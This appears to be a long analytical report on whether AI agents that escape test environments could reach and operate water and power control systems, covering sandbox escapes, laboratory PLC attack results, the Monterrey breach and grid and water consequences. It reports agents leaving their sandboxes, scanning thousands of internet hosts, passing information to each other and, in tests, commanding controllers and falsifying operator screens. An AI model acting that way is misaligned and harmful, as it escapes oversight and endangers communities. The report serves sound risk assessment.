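Suppose the tank holds eight hours' supply and an agent stops the pump. If somebody drives out and restarts it by hand after three hours, the town loses no water. If the agent has also damaged the controller, the pump cannot run by hand, and a replacement takes three days, the result is different:

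Hours without service = time to recover − time before harm begins = 72 − 8 = 64

If recovery is complete before the harm occurs, the answer is zero. Both times start at the agent's command, so recovery time includes the time it takes someone to notice. If the operator screen showed a false level, all eight hours could pass before anyone set out for the well.

### The expected harm of a series of tests

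A simple formula combines these factors:

Expected harm = runs × P(reach per run) × P(control given reach) × consequence

P stands for probability. The consequence is the average harm in runs where the agent gets control, measured in any unit, such as hours without water. In an invented example, each of 10,000 runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a waterworks. If an agent that reaches one has a 1 in 10 chance of controlling it, and the town then loses water for 20 hours, the expected harm across all the runs is 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 20 = 2 hours. About nine in ten series of 10,000 runs would do no harm, and most of the others would leave one town without water for 20 hours.

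Reach and control are not independent, so estimating them separately and then multiplying misstates the risk. A controller with a factory password and a direct internet connection is easy both to reach and to command. Suppose half of all waterworks have one like that, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent reaches it during a run and a 90% chance that an agent that reaches it can control it. The other half are well protected, with chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1%. Multiplying the average reach by the average control gives 0.00023 per run. Multiplying within each half first and then averaging gives 0.00045, about twice as much. The formula is correct only if P(control given reach) describes the plants that agents actually reach, so a figure from a laboratory test on a well-kept plant could be far too low.

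A more capable agent would probably also be better at both getting out of a sandbox and working a pump, so the two probabilities would rise together. Experts told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) says human attackers are already using AI-generated scripts against one maker's PLCs.

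An intrusion may do less harm at the plants that are easiest to reach. If those plants are small, fewer people depend on each one, though a small plant also has fewer staff to notice that something is wrong.

The runs are also not independent, because one open connection can expose a whole batch of them, and agents have passed information to each other, as in the Hugging Face and AISI cases.

### Why 1 in 23,500 and 8.2% are not general rates

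The two published sets of figures differ too much to give a single estimate of the chance of reach. Anthropic found six affected runs in 141,006, which is about 1 in 23,500, or 0.004%. AISI found ten in 122, or 8.2%, a rate about 1,900 times as high. In a series of 1,000 runs, we would expect 0.04 affected runs at Anthropic's rate and 82 at AISI's.

The figures count different things, and each has its own problems. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. If the fictional company had had a different name, the total might have been two, or about 1 in 70,500. All six runs also depended on the connection that Irregular's environment had left open. If only a small share of the 141,006 runs had such a connection, the rate among those runs was much higher than 1 in 23,500.

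AISI's rate of ten in 122 runs comes from a single challenge in which agents were deliberately given internet access. Even if the runs had been independent, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

Neither rate measures contact with a utility. To use one in the formula, a tester would also need to know what share of the affected organisations run pumps, breakers or similar equipment, and there are too few known cases to estimate that share. A better starting point is the tester's own set-up, especially whether it has a path to the internet.

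### How many industrial devices would a scan of 9,000 hosts meet?

In one of the Anthropic incidents, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet. If an agent scanned 9,000 hosts at random, the expected number of industrial hosts among them would be 9,000 times the industrial share of all hosts.

Censys's count of 134,000 gives the number of industrial hosts. The total number of hosts is harder to find. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, give 794 million services at IPv4 addresses, the older and more common type of internet address. A service is a program that answers at an address, and one host can run several. If every host ran only one, the calculation would be:

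9,000 × 134,000 ÷ 794,000,000 ≈ 1.5

If hosts ran three services each on average, there would be about 265 million hosts, and the scan would find 4.6 industrial hosts. Three is an assumption, but one is certainly too low, so a reasonable estimate is between two and five. If the agent scanned random IPv4 addresses instead, it would probably find none. The expected number is about 0.3, because nothing answers at most of the 4.3 billion possible addresses.

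Palo Alto Networks and its partners reported a much larger count, with exposed OT at 1.77 million addresses during 2024, which would raise the estimate to between 20 and 60. Part of the difference may be that Censys gives an average number of hosts, while the larger figure covers a whole year, and many devices go on and offline. For example, Cheek found 1,512 controllers of one make in the United States at a single point in time and 2,810 over a month.

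Scanning companies also differ in which devices they recognise. The SANS Internet Storm Center compared three services and found that two reported more than 100,000 industrial systems. The third reported only 61,000, mainly because it detected far fewer devices that use one common industrial protocol. Some of the apparent devices are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys lowered its figures in August 2026 after it found that some hosts were probably not industrial devices.

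Two to five hosts would not necessarily be two to five pumps. Cheek found that a sample of 434 American hosts probably belonged to about 285 sites, because many had neighbouring addresses. In a larger set, roughly a third of the hosts were cellular modems with a controller behind them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* reports that in an earlier American count, more than half of over 40,000 exposed devices used building-control protocols. Even reaching a real pump controller would put the agent only on the first rung.

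An agent's scan isn't random, so it could find more or fewer industrial controllers than a random scan would. The agent in the Anthropic incident was looking for a substitute target, and such a search tends to follow names, links and neighbouring addresses. A scan of a cloud provider's network would find almost no real controllers, because utilities install those on site. A search for water companies could find many, and one block of addresses in Cheek's sample contained 19 industrial hosts. Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have used search engines such as Censys to find vulnerable systems, so an agent might not need to scan at all.

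### When billing or records stop the service

The ladder is a poor guide to severity in some of the best-known cases. In February 2020, ransomware spread from an American gas operator's office network to the computers behind its operator screens. It did not reach the PLCs, and the operator kept control of the pipeline. According to Hammer, the company still shut the pipeline down for about two days because staff could no longer monitor it. In 2021, attackers hit the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution.

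Neither attacker had to send a command to a pump to stop the flow. The companies stopped it themselves because they could not see the process or could not be sure how far the intruder had got. The Colonial attack was on the third rung. The gas operator's case was a loss of view, which an attacker can cause with the same methods that disable office computers. An agent that left traces in a utility's office network could also cause a shutdown, even if it was not targeting the equipment.

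Attackers can reach a controller without causing major disruption. At Aliquippa, the operators took the compromised controller offline and ran the station by hand. CISA said that none of the attacks on more than 100 exposed water systems in July 2026 had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

A rung therefore describes access, but the harm also depends on how long the service can run without the affected system. The subtraction used for the tank also works for office systems. A waterworks could probably keep pumping if its bills went out a month late, but a hospital that loses its patient records may have only minutes before treatment suffers.

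## Can today's agents operate industrial equipment once they reach it?

Some agents can operate industrial equipment, at least in a laboratory. In tests during 2026, agents changed values in real PLCs, held simulated processes in harmful states and moved a robotic arm. The best models did far better than the others but still failed in some attempts. Outside the laboratory, the closest published case is a break-in at a Mexican water utility, where a human attacker relied heavily on AI models but apparently never got into the control systems.

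Some of the tests start the agent in an office network or outside the plant, so it can fail before it reaches a controller. Others give the agent access to a controller from the start and measure only what it can do with that access.

### From the office network to the controls

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps, some of them in ordinary IT systems. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on it in April 2026, the model got stuck on the IT steps, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

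AISI then received a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which AISI reported in May as the first completion by any model. It also took over the 32-step company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the version tested in April.

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a single success shows that the model can carry out every step, including those that involve the control system. The model also improved within weeks without a change of name, so a test of an early checkpoint can understate the finished model's abilities. AISI does not appear to have published a Cooling Tower result for any later model.

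Booz Allen's test, published in October 2026, used physical equipment. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, has an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The devices are arranged in layered zones, as in a working factory. The testers told the models the boundaries of the subnets (sections of the network) but gave them no engineering documents, program code or guidance on OT.

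The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. For the last objective, they found the arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to go from breaking through the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone. Help Net Security does not give the number of attempts, so the results show that the models achieved each objective at least once, but not how often they failed.

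One gateway in the SCADA part of the network had open, authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The model recognised that it could send commands to those controllers and falsify the operator screens at the same time. Breaking into that one gateway would therefore have brought the model close to the highest level of access, where staff could not trust their screens.

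Firewalls, network zones and security software on the computers slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got past such obstacles by changing their approach. A local setting is a stronger obstacle if only a person standing at the machine can change it.

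The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so it is unknown what they would have done without that requirement. The arm's movement still shows that a model could work out and send the right commands.

### What agents can do with a PLC

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) left out the office network, gave each agent the network address of a PLC, and told the agent to cause a harmful state in the process that the PLC controlled. The agent had a description of the process and could see some of its readings. It had no information about which communication protocol the PLC used, what each stored value controlled, or how the control program worked. It could take up to 100 actions within one hour.

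The researchers used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers. The tanks and heaters were simulated, but each PLC ran a real control program, received simulated sensor readings and sent back commands that changed the simulation. The researchers ran each of five models three times on every combination of the four PLCs and four processes, for a total of 240 runs.

An agent succeeded if it kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds. Agents did this in 75 runs, or 31%. The researchers also recorded how far each run got:

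| Stage | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed a stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Almost every agent that could read the PLC (the fourth rung on the ladder of access) could also change it (the fifth). The researchers had deliberately set up the PLCs to accept changes, so at a plant that restricts changes, fewer of the agents that could read a PLC would also be able to change it.

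Most of the early failures came from unfamiliar protocols. Of the 98 runs in which the agent never read any data, 96 involved the same two PLCs. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a software controller with one widely used protocol, and in all 60 runs the agents changed a value that affects the process. They concluded that an obscure protocol slows agents down but should not count as lasting protection.

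Among agents that had changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded with a single tank, but only 11 of 33 succeeded with four connected tanks, where raising the level in one tank disturbed the others. When the researchers repeated 90 of the runs with more detailed process readings, the success rate among agents that had changed a relevant value rose from 44% to 64%.

Success rates varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs and at least once with every combination of PLC and process. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. Low scores may partly reflect refusals, which counted as failures. But GPT 5.5 also did better among runs in which the model changed a relevant value, succeeding in 38 of 40, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined.

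"Harmful" had a fairly mild meaning in these tests. In the single-tank exercise, the agent had to keep the water above its proper range, at more than 85%, for half a minute, but the tank did not have to overflow. The control program's protection against high levels started only at 90%, so the agent could succeed without triggering it. The researchers did not test whether an agent that succeeded could also have damaged equipment.

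### Running new code on a PLC

The agents in that experiment used functions that a PLC normally offers to other computers. Making a PLC run an attacker's own code is harder but could give finer control over the device. In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported an attempt to do this with Claude.

Forescout gave Claude a working attack on one PLC and asked it to adapt the attack to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Claude also had a copy of the target's built-in software and a real device to test on. A researcher worked with it throughout, supplying technical detail, correcting false leads and steering it away from dead ends.

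Claude eventually succeeded. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of working time over several days and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. Once its code ran reliably, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes. When it tried to extend the attack into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely, it permanently broke the device.

Forescout acknowledged that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without breaking the PLC. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that an agent could adapt the attack alone. However, newer models may do better than the ones Forescout used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In AISI's April tests on the company network, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

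An attacker seldom needs this kind of access. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, which would have been enough to stop a pump.

### Why a 90% planning score is not a 90% attack rate

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported much higher success rates from a study by the security company Frenos. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. In 2,520 of them, the model received information about an industrial system and had to write a complete plan for an attack that would achieve a given objective.

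Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered among the most capable available, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%.

The high and low figures appear to describe different models doing the same task. They do not mean that 90% of the plans looked workable and a third of those worked. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check why some capable ones did so badly, though refusals are one possible reason.

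Small differences in skill could be another explanation, because a plan fails if any necessary step is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan has ten steps and that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the others. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will produce a sound plan in 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of attempts. At 87% per step, the figure drops to 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25%. A model that succeeds in 25% of attempts may therefore need only a modest improvement at each step to close most of the gap with one that succeeds in 90%.

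A sound plan of attack can still fail, because controllers reject commands and processes respond in ways the plan did not foresee. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 62 of the 137 agents that found and changed a relevant value still missed their goal. Frenos's 90% is best read as a measure of how well some models understand an industrial network that has been described to them. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the software around the models was fairly simple and that better tools could have raised their scores.

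### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, with the help of commercial AI models. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI models had written, and published its findings in May.

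According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker collected. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude came across a server with an industrial gateway, which passes data between OT and office systems, and an attached platform for monitoring and controlling equipment. Although nobody had told it about industrial systems and the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them, Claude recognised what the gateway was for and identified it as a valuable target.

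Claude then tried many passwords on the gateway's login page, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into OT.

By reaching the gateway, the attacker had gained only the first level of access. The next levels may have been close, since one gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory led to 14 devices, and the gateway in Monterrey was used for control as well as monitoring. Claude's failure to guess a password seems to have kept the attacker from going further, although the attacker might have met other barriers after logging in.

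Dragos concluded that current models do not give attackers new abilities against industrial systems, but do make those systems more visible to an intruder already in the office network. It found that Claude had identified the gateway within hours. A human attacker without industrial experience would normally take much longer. An agent that strayed into a utility's office network during a test might also notice such a gateway. However, a person directed the Monterrey attack, and nothing in the case suggests that Claude would have entered the utility on its own initiative.

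### Faster attacks with familiar methods

By late 2026 attackers no longer had to build such a set-up themselves, because they could use ready-made agentic offensive frameworks. These programs connect language models to hacking tools and automate much of an attack. One of them, ARTEX, appeared in July. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that in some intrusions attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

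CISA followed with a wider alert on 30 November. It had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not say how many. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes CISA as saying that the frameworks let attackers work faster and target more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit.

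Neither press account of the alerts describes an agent operating industrial equipment, and an energy company on the FBI's list may have lost only office data. But the alerts are consistent with what happened in Monterrey and in Booz Allen's laboratory, where the models also used known methods and mainly reduced the time and specialist knowledge needed. If the methods are already known, the usual protections should still work where owners have installed them.

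Until now, many small utilities could hope that attackers would not bother with them. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that they can rely on this less and less. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, he says, but agents are cheap enough to examine everybody closely. An unusual old controller at a small waterworks would then get attention that only large companies used to receive.

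These attacks often don't use the strongest models. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, partly because these did not noticeably resist requests described as security testing. A different DeepSeek model came last in the PLC experiment, succeeding in 5 of 48 runs. Developers, by contrast, run cyber evaluations on their most capable models and often switch off the filters. An agent that left such an evaluation could be better at operating a PLC than the agents most criminals were using in 2026.

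### How far the laboratory results carry over

The laboratory tests made the agent's work easier in different ways:

| Test | Where the agent started | Equipment | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Cooling Tower | Inside the network | Simulated | No active defenders |
| Booz Allen's testbed | Outside the boundary | Real | Firewalls, zones, security software |
| Zhou and colleagues | In contact with the PLC | Real PLCs, simulated processes | Limits in the control program |
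| Forescout | In contact with the PLC, with a working attack on a similar one | Real PLC | None reported |
| Frenos | Nowhere; planning only | None | None to overcome |

A competent security team could have stopped some of these agents, but as of July, AISI had still not added active defenders to its ranges. Booz Allen said its methods for countering AI attackers had cut their success by more than 95% in testing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. At that rate, an attack that had worked in 80% of attempts would work in fewer than 4%.

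Defenders can stop an attack only if somebody is watching and acts in time. Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to shut down a live system takes an hour. In one run in Booz Allen's laboratory, the model was acting inside the control zone after just over 16 minutes. The lack of defenders in the tests is therefore a good reason to doubt that these agents could take over a large power company with a staffed control room and a practised response, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could take over a waterworks where nobody works at night.

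The testers also supplied information that an agent might not have in a real attack. The agents in the PLC experiment received a description of the process and might have changed values at random without it. Frenos described its targets to the models, and Forescout supplied most of an attack. These tests can't show that an agent would carry out a whole attack alone. However, Booz Allen's models received almost no information, and Claude found the gateway in Monterrey by itself. The agents working on the four PLCs also had to work out the protocol and what the stored values meant, which used to require an experienced engineer.

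In every test, the agent had instructions to attack, or at least to plan an attack. The results therefore show how well agents can do this when told to, but they don't show how often an agent with some other task would start changing set points.

Several of the testers profit from concern about industrial attacks. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the company's monitoring service for OT, and Frenos, Dragos and Forescout sell security products. This commercial interest matters most for Frenos, because nobody can repeat a test on unnamed models, and for the 16-minute run, because the only evidence for it is Booz Allen's own account. It matters less for Dragos and Forescout, whose main findings were that the models had no new industrial abilities and needed a great deal of help. The evidence that agents can operate real PLCs does not depend on these companies, since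 Zhou and colleagues work at universities in China and the United Kingdom and AISI is a government institute.

The PLC experiment used simplified simulations of tanks and heaters, so it could not show physical damage, and it had no operators who might notice a strange reading and intervene. However, commercial PLCs accepted the agents' changes, and their control programs often failed to correct the result. The protective limits were part of the same programs that the agents were trying to defeat. An unconnected float switch, like the one at the small waterworks, would still work even if an agent changed the set points.

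## What could happen to electricity and water supplies?

An agent that can change a set point may be able to stop a pump or open a circuit breaker, but people lose water or power only if the rest of the network cannot make up for the loss. A waterworks usually has hours of stored water. A power grid stores hardly any energy and has only seconds to react, but it has spare power stations, whereas a small waterworks has no equivalent.

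The cases below are attacks by people, except for one disputed event that may have been an employee's mistake. They are evidence of what can be done with the equipment, but they don't show what an AI agent under test would do.

### Balance and frequency

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. The large generators are heavy machines that spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When a power station suddenly disconnects, the remaining generators briefly make up the lost supply with energy from their own spinning. This slows them down, and the frequency falls.

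A short formula gives the speed of the fall in the first instant:

Fall in frequency per second = ΔP × f ÷ (2 × H × S)

ΔP is the lost generation and f is the normal frequency. S is the combined rating of the connected generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated output. The formula includes a 2 because a machine's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy loses only about 0.5% of its speed.

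Take a 50 Hz grid with 30,000 MVA of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and suppose it loses 1,000 MW:

1,000 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30,000) ≈ 0.2 Hz per second

If nothing responded, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in about five seconds. Control rooms can't organise a response by telephone that quickly, so grid operators keep batteries and partly loaded power stations ready to add power automatically. If these reserves replace the missing 1,000 MW at a steady rate over five seconds, the frequency stops falling at about 49.5 Hz. If they take ten seconds, it falls to about 49 Hz. Slower power stations then take over and return the frequency to normal within minutes.

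Grids in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers automatically when their frequency falls to 49 Hz. This load shedding cuts off some districts so that the others keep their supply. If it isn't enough, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, and the whole grid can lose power. Restarting it takes many hours, partly because most power stations need outside electricity to start up.

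Britain reached the load-shedding stage on 9 August 2019 without any attack. Lightning struck, and within about two minutes a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators stopped. Together they had been producing almost 1,900 MW, more than the reserves could replace. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. Their power was back within about 45 minutes, but trains were disrupted for much longer.

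Voltage problems can also bring down a grid. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one after another. Spain's grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, but the case gives an idea of how long a national blackout can last.

### One substation or many

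If an agent opened the breakers at a substation that supplies one town, the town would lose power and the grid's frequency would rise slightly because demand had fallen. Operators plan for the loss of any single power station or major line, so losing one substation normally causes a local blackout at worst. Losing a substation that connects a large power station would be more serious, though the grid's reserves should cover that too.

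Commands sent to many sites at once are a different problem, because operators do not hold enough reserves to cover several large losses at the same time. When some lines go out of service, the others carry more power. Protective relays may then disconnect the overloaded lines, which pushes the power onto still fewer lines. Disconnecting the lines protects equipment from damage, but it can spread a blackout.

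According to the formula, if a 20 MW generator stopped on the grid in the example, the frequency would fall by only 0.004 Hz per second. To match the loss of 1,000 MW, somebody would have to stop 50 such generators within moments of each other, and all 50 would have to be running at the time.

Having many sites gives less protection when one central system can control them all. Hammer notes that most modern electricity meters contain a switch that lets the power company cut off supply remotely, for example when a customer moves out. If somebody switched off 500,000 homes that were each using 1 kW, the grid would suddenly have 500 MW too much generation, and the frequency would rise by about 0.1 Hz per second. Hammer found no documented case of a malicious mass disconnection.

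Relays can also be targets. Help Net Security reports that a model in Booz Allen's laboratory found a protective relay, identified it as important for safety, and worked out a way that might have let it take control. The result does not show that a model could disturb a grid.

### Attacks on power supplies

On 23 December 2015, human attackers took over the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Roughly 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The attackers had also destroyed the software in devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, and the control rooms were still not fully working more than two months later.

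A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv using malware that could send commands to breakers by itself. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for around an hour. Hammer describes the two attacks together as affecting 230,000 customers for six hours, but those numbers are from the 2015 attack alone. He also calls them the only confirmed cases of a cyberattack cutting power. The security company Mandiant has since described another in Ukraine, in October 2022, which coincided with missile strikes.

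Specialists spent months preparing the attacks that caused Ukraine's 2015 and 2016 blackouts, and the national grid kept running through both. The attacks are good evidence that an intruder can turn off the power for a city or region, and that crews who can reach the substations can often restore it the same day.

In December 2025, attackers targeted Poland's energy system. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, says they tried to cause disruption through distributed energy resources, meaning small generators and batteries spread across the grid. According to CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, the targets included more than 30 wind and solar farms. The attackers cut communication between these sites and the grid operators, but the sites kept generating electricity.

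Britain and European Union countries blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter if it had succeeded, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*. CERT Polska gives a very similar figure for the number of customers who get their heating from a power plant that was also attacked, so the 500,000 estimate may refer to heating rather than electricity.

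The British case of July 2026 is harder to assess. A cyberattack put a small power plant out of action for four days. The Telegraph, which broke the story, blamed hackers linked to Iran. The government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not say who was responsible, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). Envirotec's *Iran linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) quotes the energy minister, Michael Shanks, as saying "nobody lost power".

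The plant was reportedly a gas-fired peaker, which runs for a few hours a week when demand is high or the wind is weak. The government has not said whether the attackers reached its controls or the owner disconnected the plant as a precaution, according to ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told ITPro that, if the press reports are correct, the attackers apparently reset an exposed programmable logic controller and locked out its owner.

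SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) argues that four days is too long for a power plant to recover. That would be a fair criticism if customers needed the plant's electricity. But if the plant was a peaker, which runs only when demand is high, and wasn't needed that week, its owner might reasonably have taken longer to check everything before restarting it. The four days may therefore be a poor measure of how long a repair takes.

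Phil Tonkin of Dragos said in SecurityWeek that the grid can easily manage without one such plant, but that attackers could often repeat an attack like this at many sites. A government source told the Telegraph that the plant was well below the size at which operators must legally report a cyberattack. Officials might therefore be slow to see the pattern if attackers were stopping small plants one at a time.

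| Attack | Who lost power | How long | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 230,000 customers | Up to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand; control rooms impaired for months |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Customers using about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity | About an hour | Staff restored the substation by hand |
| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody reported | No blackout | Owners had to restore communication with the sites |
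| United Kingdom, July 2026 | Nobody | Plant offline for four days | Not disclosed |

### Eight hours of water

A water tank gives staff time to notice a fault and act. If a tank holds 1,000 m³ and the town uses 125 m³ an hour, the supply lasts eight hours after the pump stops. It lasts only four hours if the tank is half full or the town is using water twice as fast.

Staff can use all of that time only if they know straight away that the pump has stopped. If the first alarm comes when the tank is down to 40%, they have 400 ÷ 125 = 3.2 hours left to drive to the well and start the pump by hand. If the alarm never comes, customers may be the first to notice, but their taps run almost normally until the tank is nearly empty. Tap pressure depends on the height of the water above the tap, at about 1 bar for every 10 metres. A tank on a hill 40 metres above the town gives about 4 bar, and a 3-metre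 drop in the water level reduces this only to 3.7.

Some systems have no raised tank and rely on pumps to maintain the pressure. If those pumps stop, customers may lose pressure within minutes.

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, CISA and other US agencies, reports that attackers have already disabled shutdowns and alarms by changing PLC programs, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. An operator who saw the plant working would have had little reason to inspect the program.

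### Why a pressure drop leads to a boil-water notice

Clean water leaks out of water pipes as long as the pressure inside is higher than outside. If the pressure drops too far, dirty groundwater can seep in through the same cracks. Water can also flow back into the mains from a customer's pipes, for example through a hose left in a pond.

A utility that has lost pressure usually cannot tell at first whether germs have entered the pipes. As a precaution, it asks customers to boil their drinking water while it restores the pressure, flushes the pipes and tests samples for bacteria. The tests take about a day, so a pump failure of an hour or two can leave people boiling water for much longer. Boiling kills germs but does not remove chemicals, so it would not help if the treatment plant had added too much of a chemical.

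### What stands between a wrong dose and the tap

Treatment plants add small amounts of chemicals to water, such as chlorine to kill germs and sodium hydroxide to make the water less acidic. An agent that could change a dosing set point might try to add too much, but a well-designed plant has several barriers between the setting and a customer:

- The controller can reject values outside a permitted range.
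- The dosing pump has a maximum rate. If it can deliver only twice the normal dose, a setting a hundred times too high still gives twice the normal dose.
- The treated water mixes with water already in a storage tank.
- An analyser measures the water and can sound an alarm or stop the pump.
- Staff take samples and watch the readings.

A small plant may lack some of these barriers. They are also weaker against too little disinfectant than against too much. A pump's maximum rate does not help if somebody turns the pump off, and customers cannot see or taste germs. Chlorine already in the pipes gives some temporary protection, and a boil-water notice would help once staff noticed the problem.

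The best-known alleged attack of this kind happened in Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021. The local sheriff said an intruder had used remote-access software to raise the sodium hydroxide setting to more than 100 times its normal level. An operator saw the change and reversed it within minutes. The sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that other checks would have caught the problem first.

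Two years later, the former city manager said an employee, not an intruder, had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted cyber intrusion. The Oldsmar incident is therefore weak evidence that hackers have tried to poison a town. Whoever made the change, the control system accepted a dangerous setting and an attentive person corrected it.

Barriers against an overdose have failed completely, though not because of an attack. In May 1992, faulty equipment and poor monitoring let too much fluoride into the water of Hooper Bay, a village in Alaska. One person died, and researchers later estimated that almost 300 had been poisoned. Hammer's review of official records found no cyberattack that had delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

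An attacker who changed the chemicals at a sewage works would be unlikely to poison drinking water. Hammer points out that treated wastewater normally goes into a river. Where a town reuses it, the water first passes through another full treatment process. But if an agent controlled a sewage works and the pumps stopped, untreated sewage could flood streets or pollute a river.

### From Aliquippa to Minnesota

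In November 2023, attackers hacked a controller at an Aliquippa water station and left a message on its screen announcing the hack. The station supplied two townships, and staff kept it running by hand. In January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The attacks inconvenienced staff and wasted water, and in both cases the attackers had enough access to interfere with real equipment.

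The attacks of July 2026 affected many more places at once. On 26 and 27 July attackers hit the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes the effects in four cities:

- **Braham:** The treatment plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until it restarted.
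- **Plymouth:** Two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations lost their cellular connections, and staff ran them manually.
- **South St. Paul:** Automated controls were affected, but the services continued.
- **Maple Plain:** Automated controls were affected here too. The city kept its services running and declared a local emergency to support its response.

Braham temporarily could not produce more water, so it asked customers to use less to make the stored water last longer. If customers in the earlier example halved their use, the supply would last sixteen hours instead of eight. National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) confirms that limited stored water was the reason for such requests. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that one Minnesota plant was offline for a few hours, which probably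 refers to Braham.

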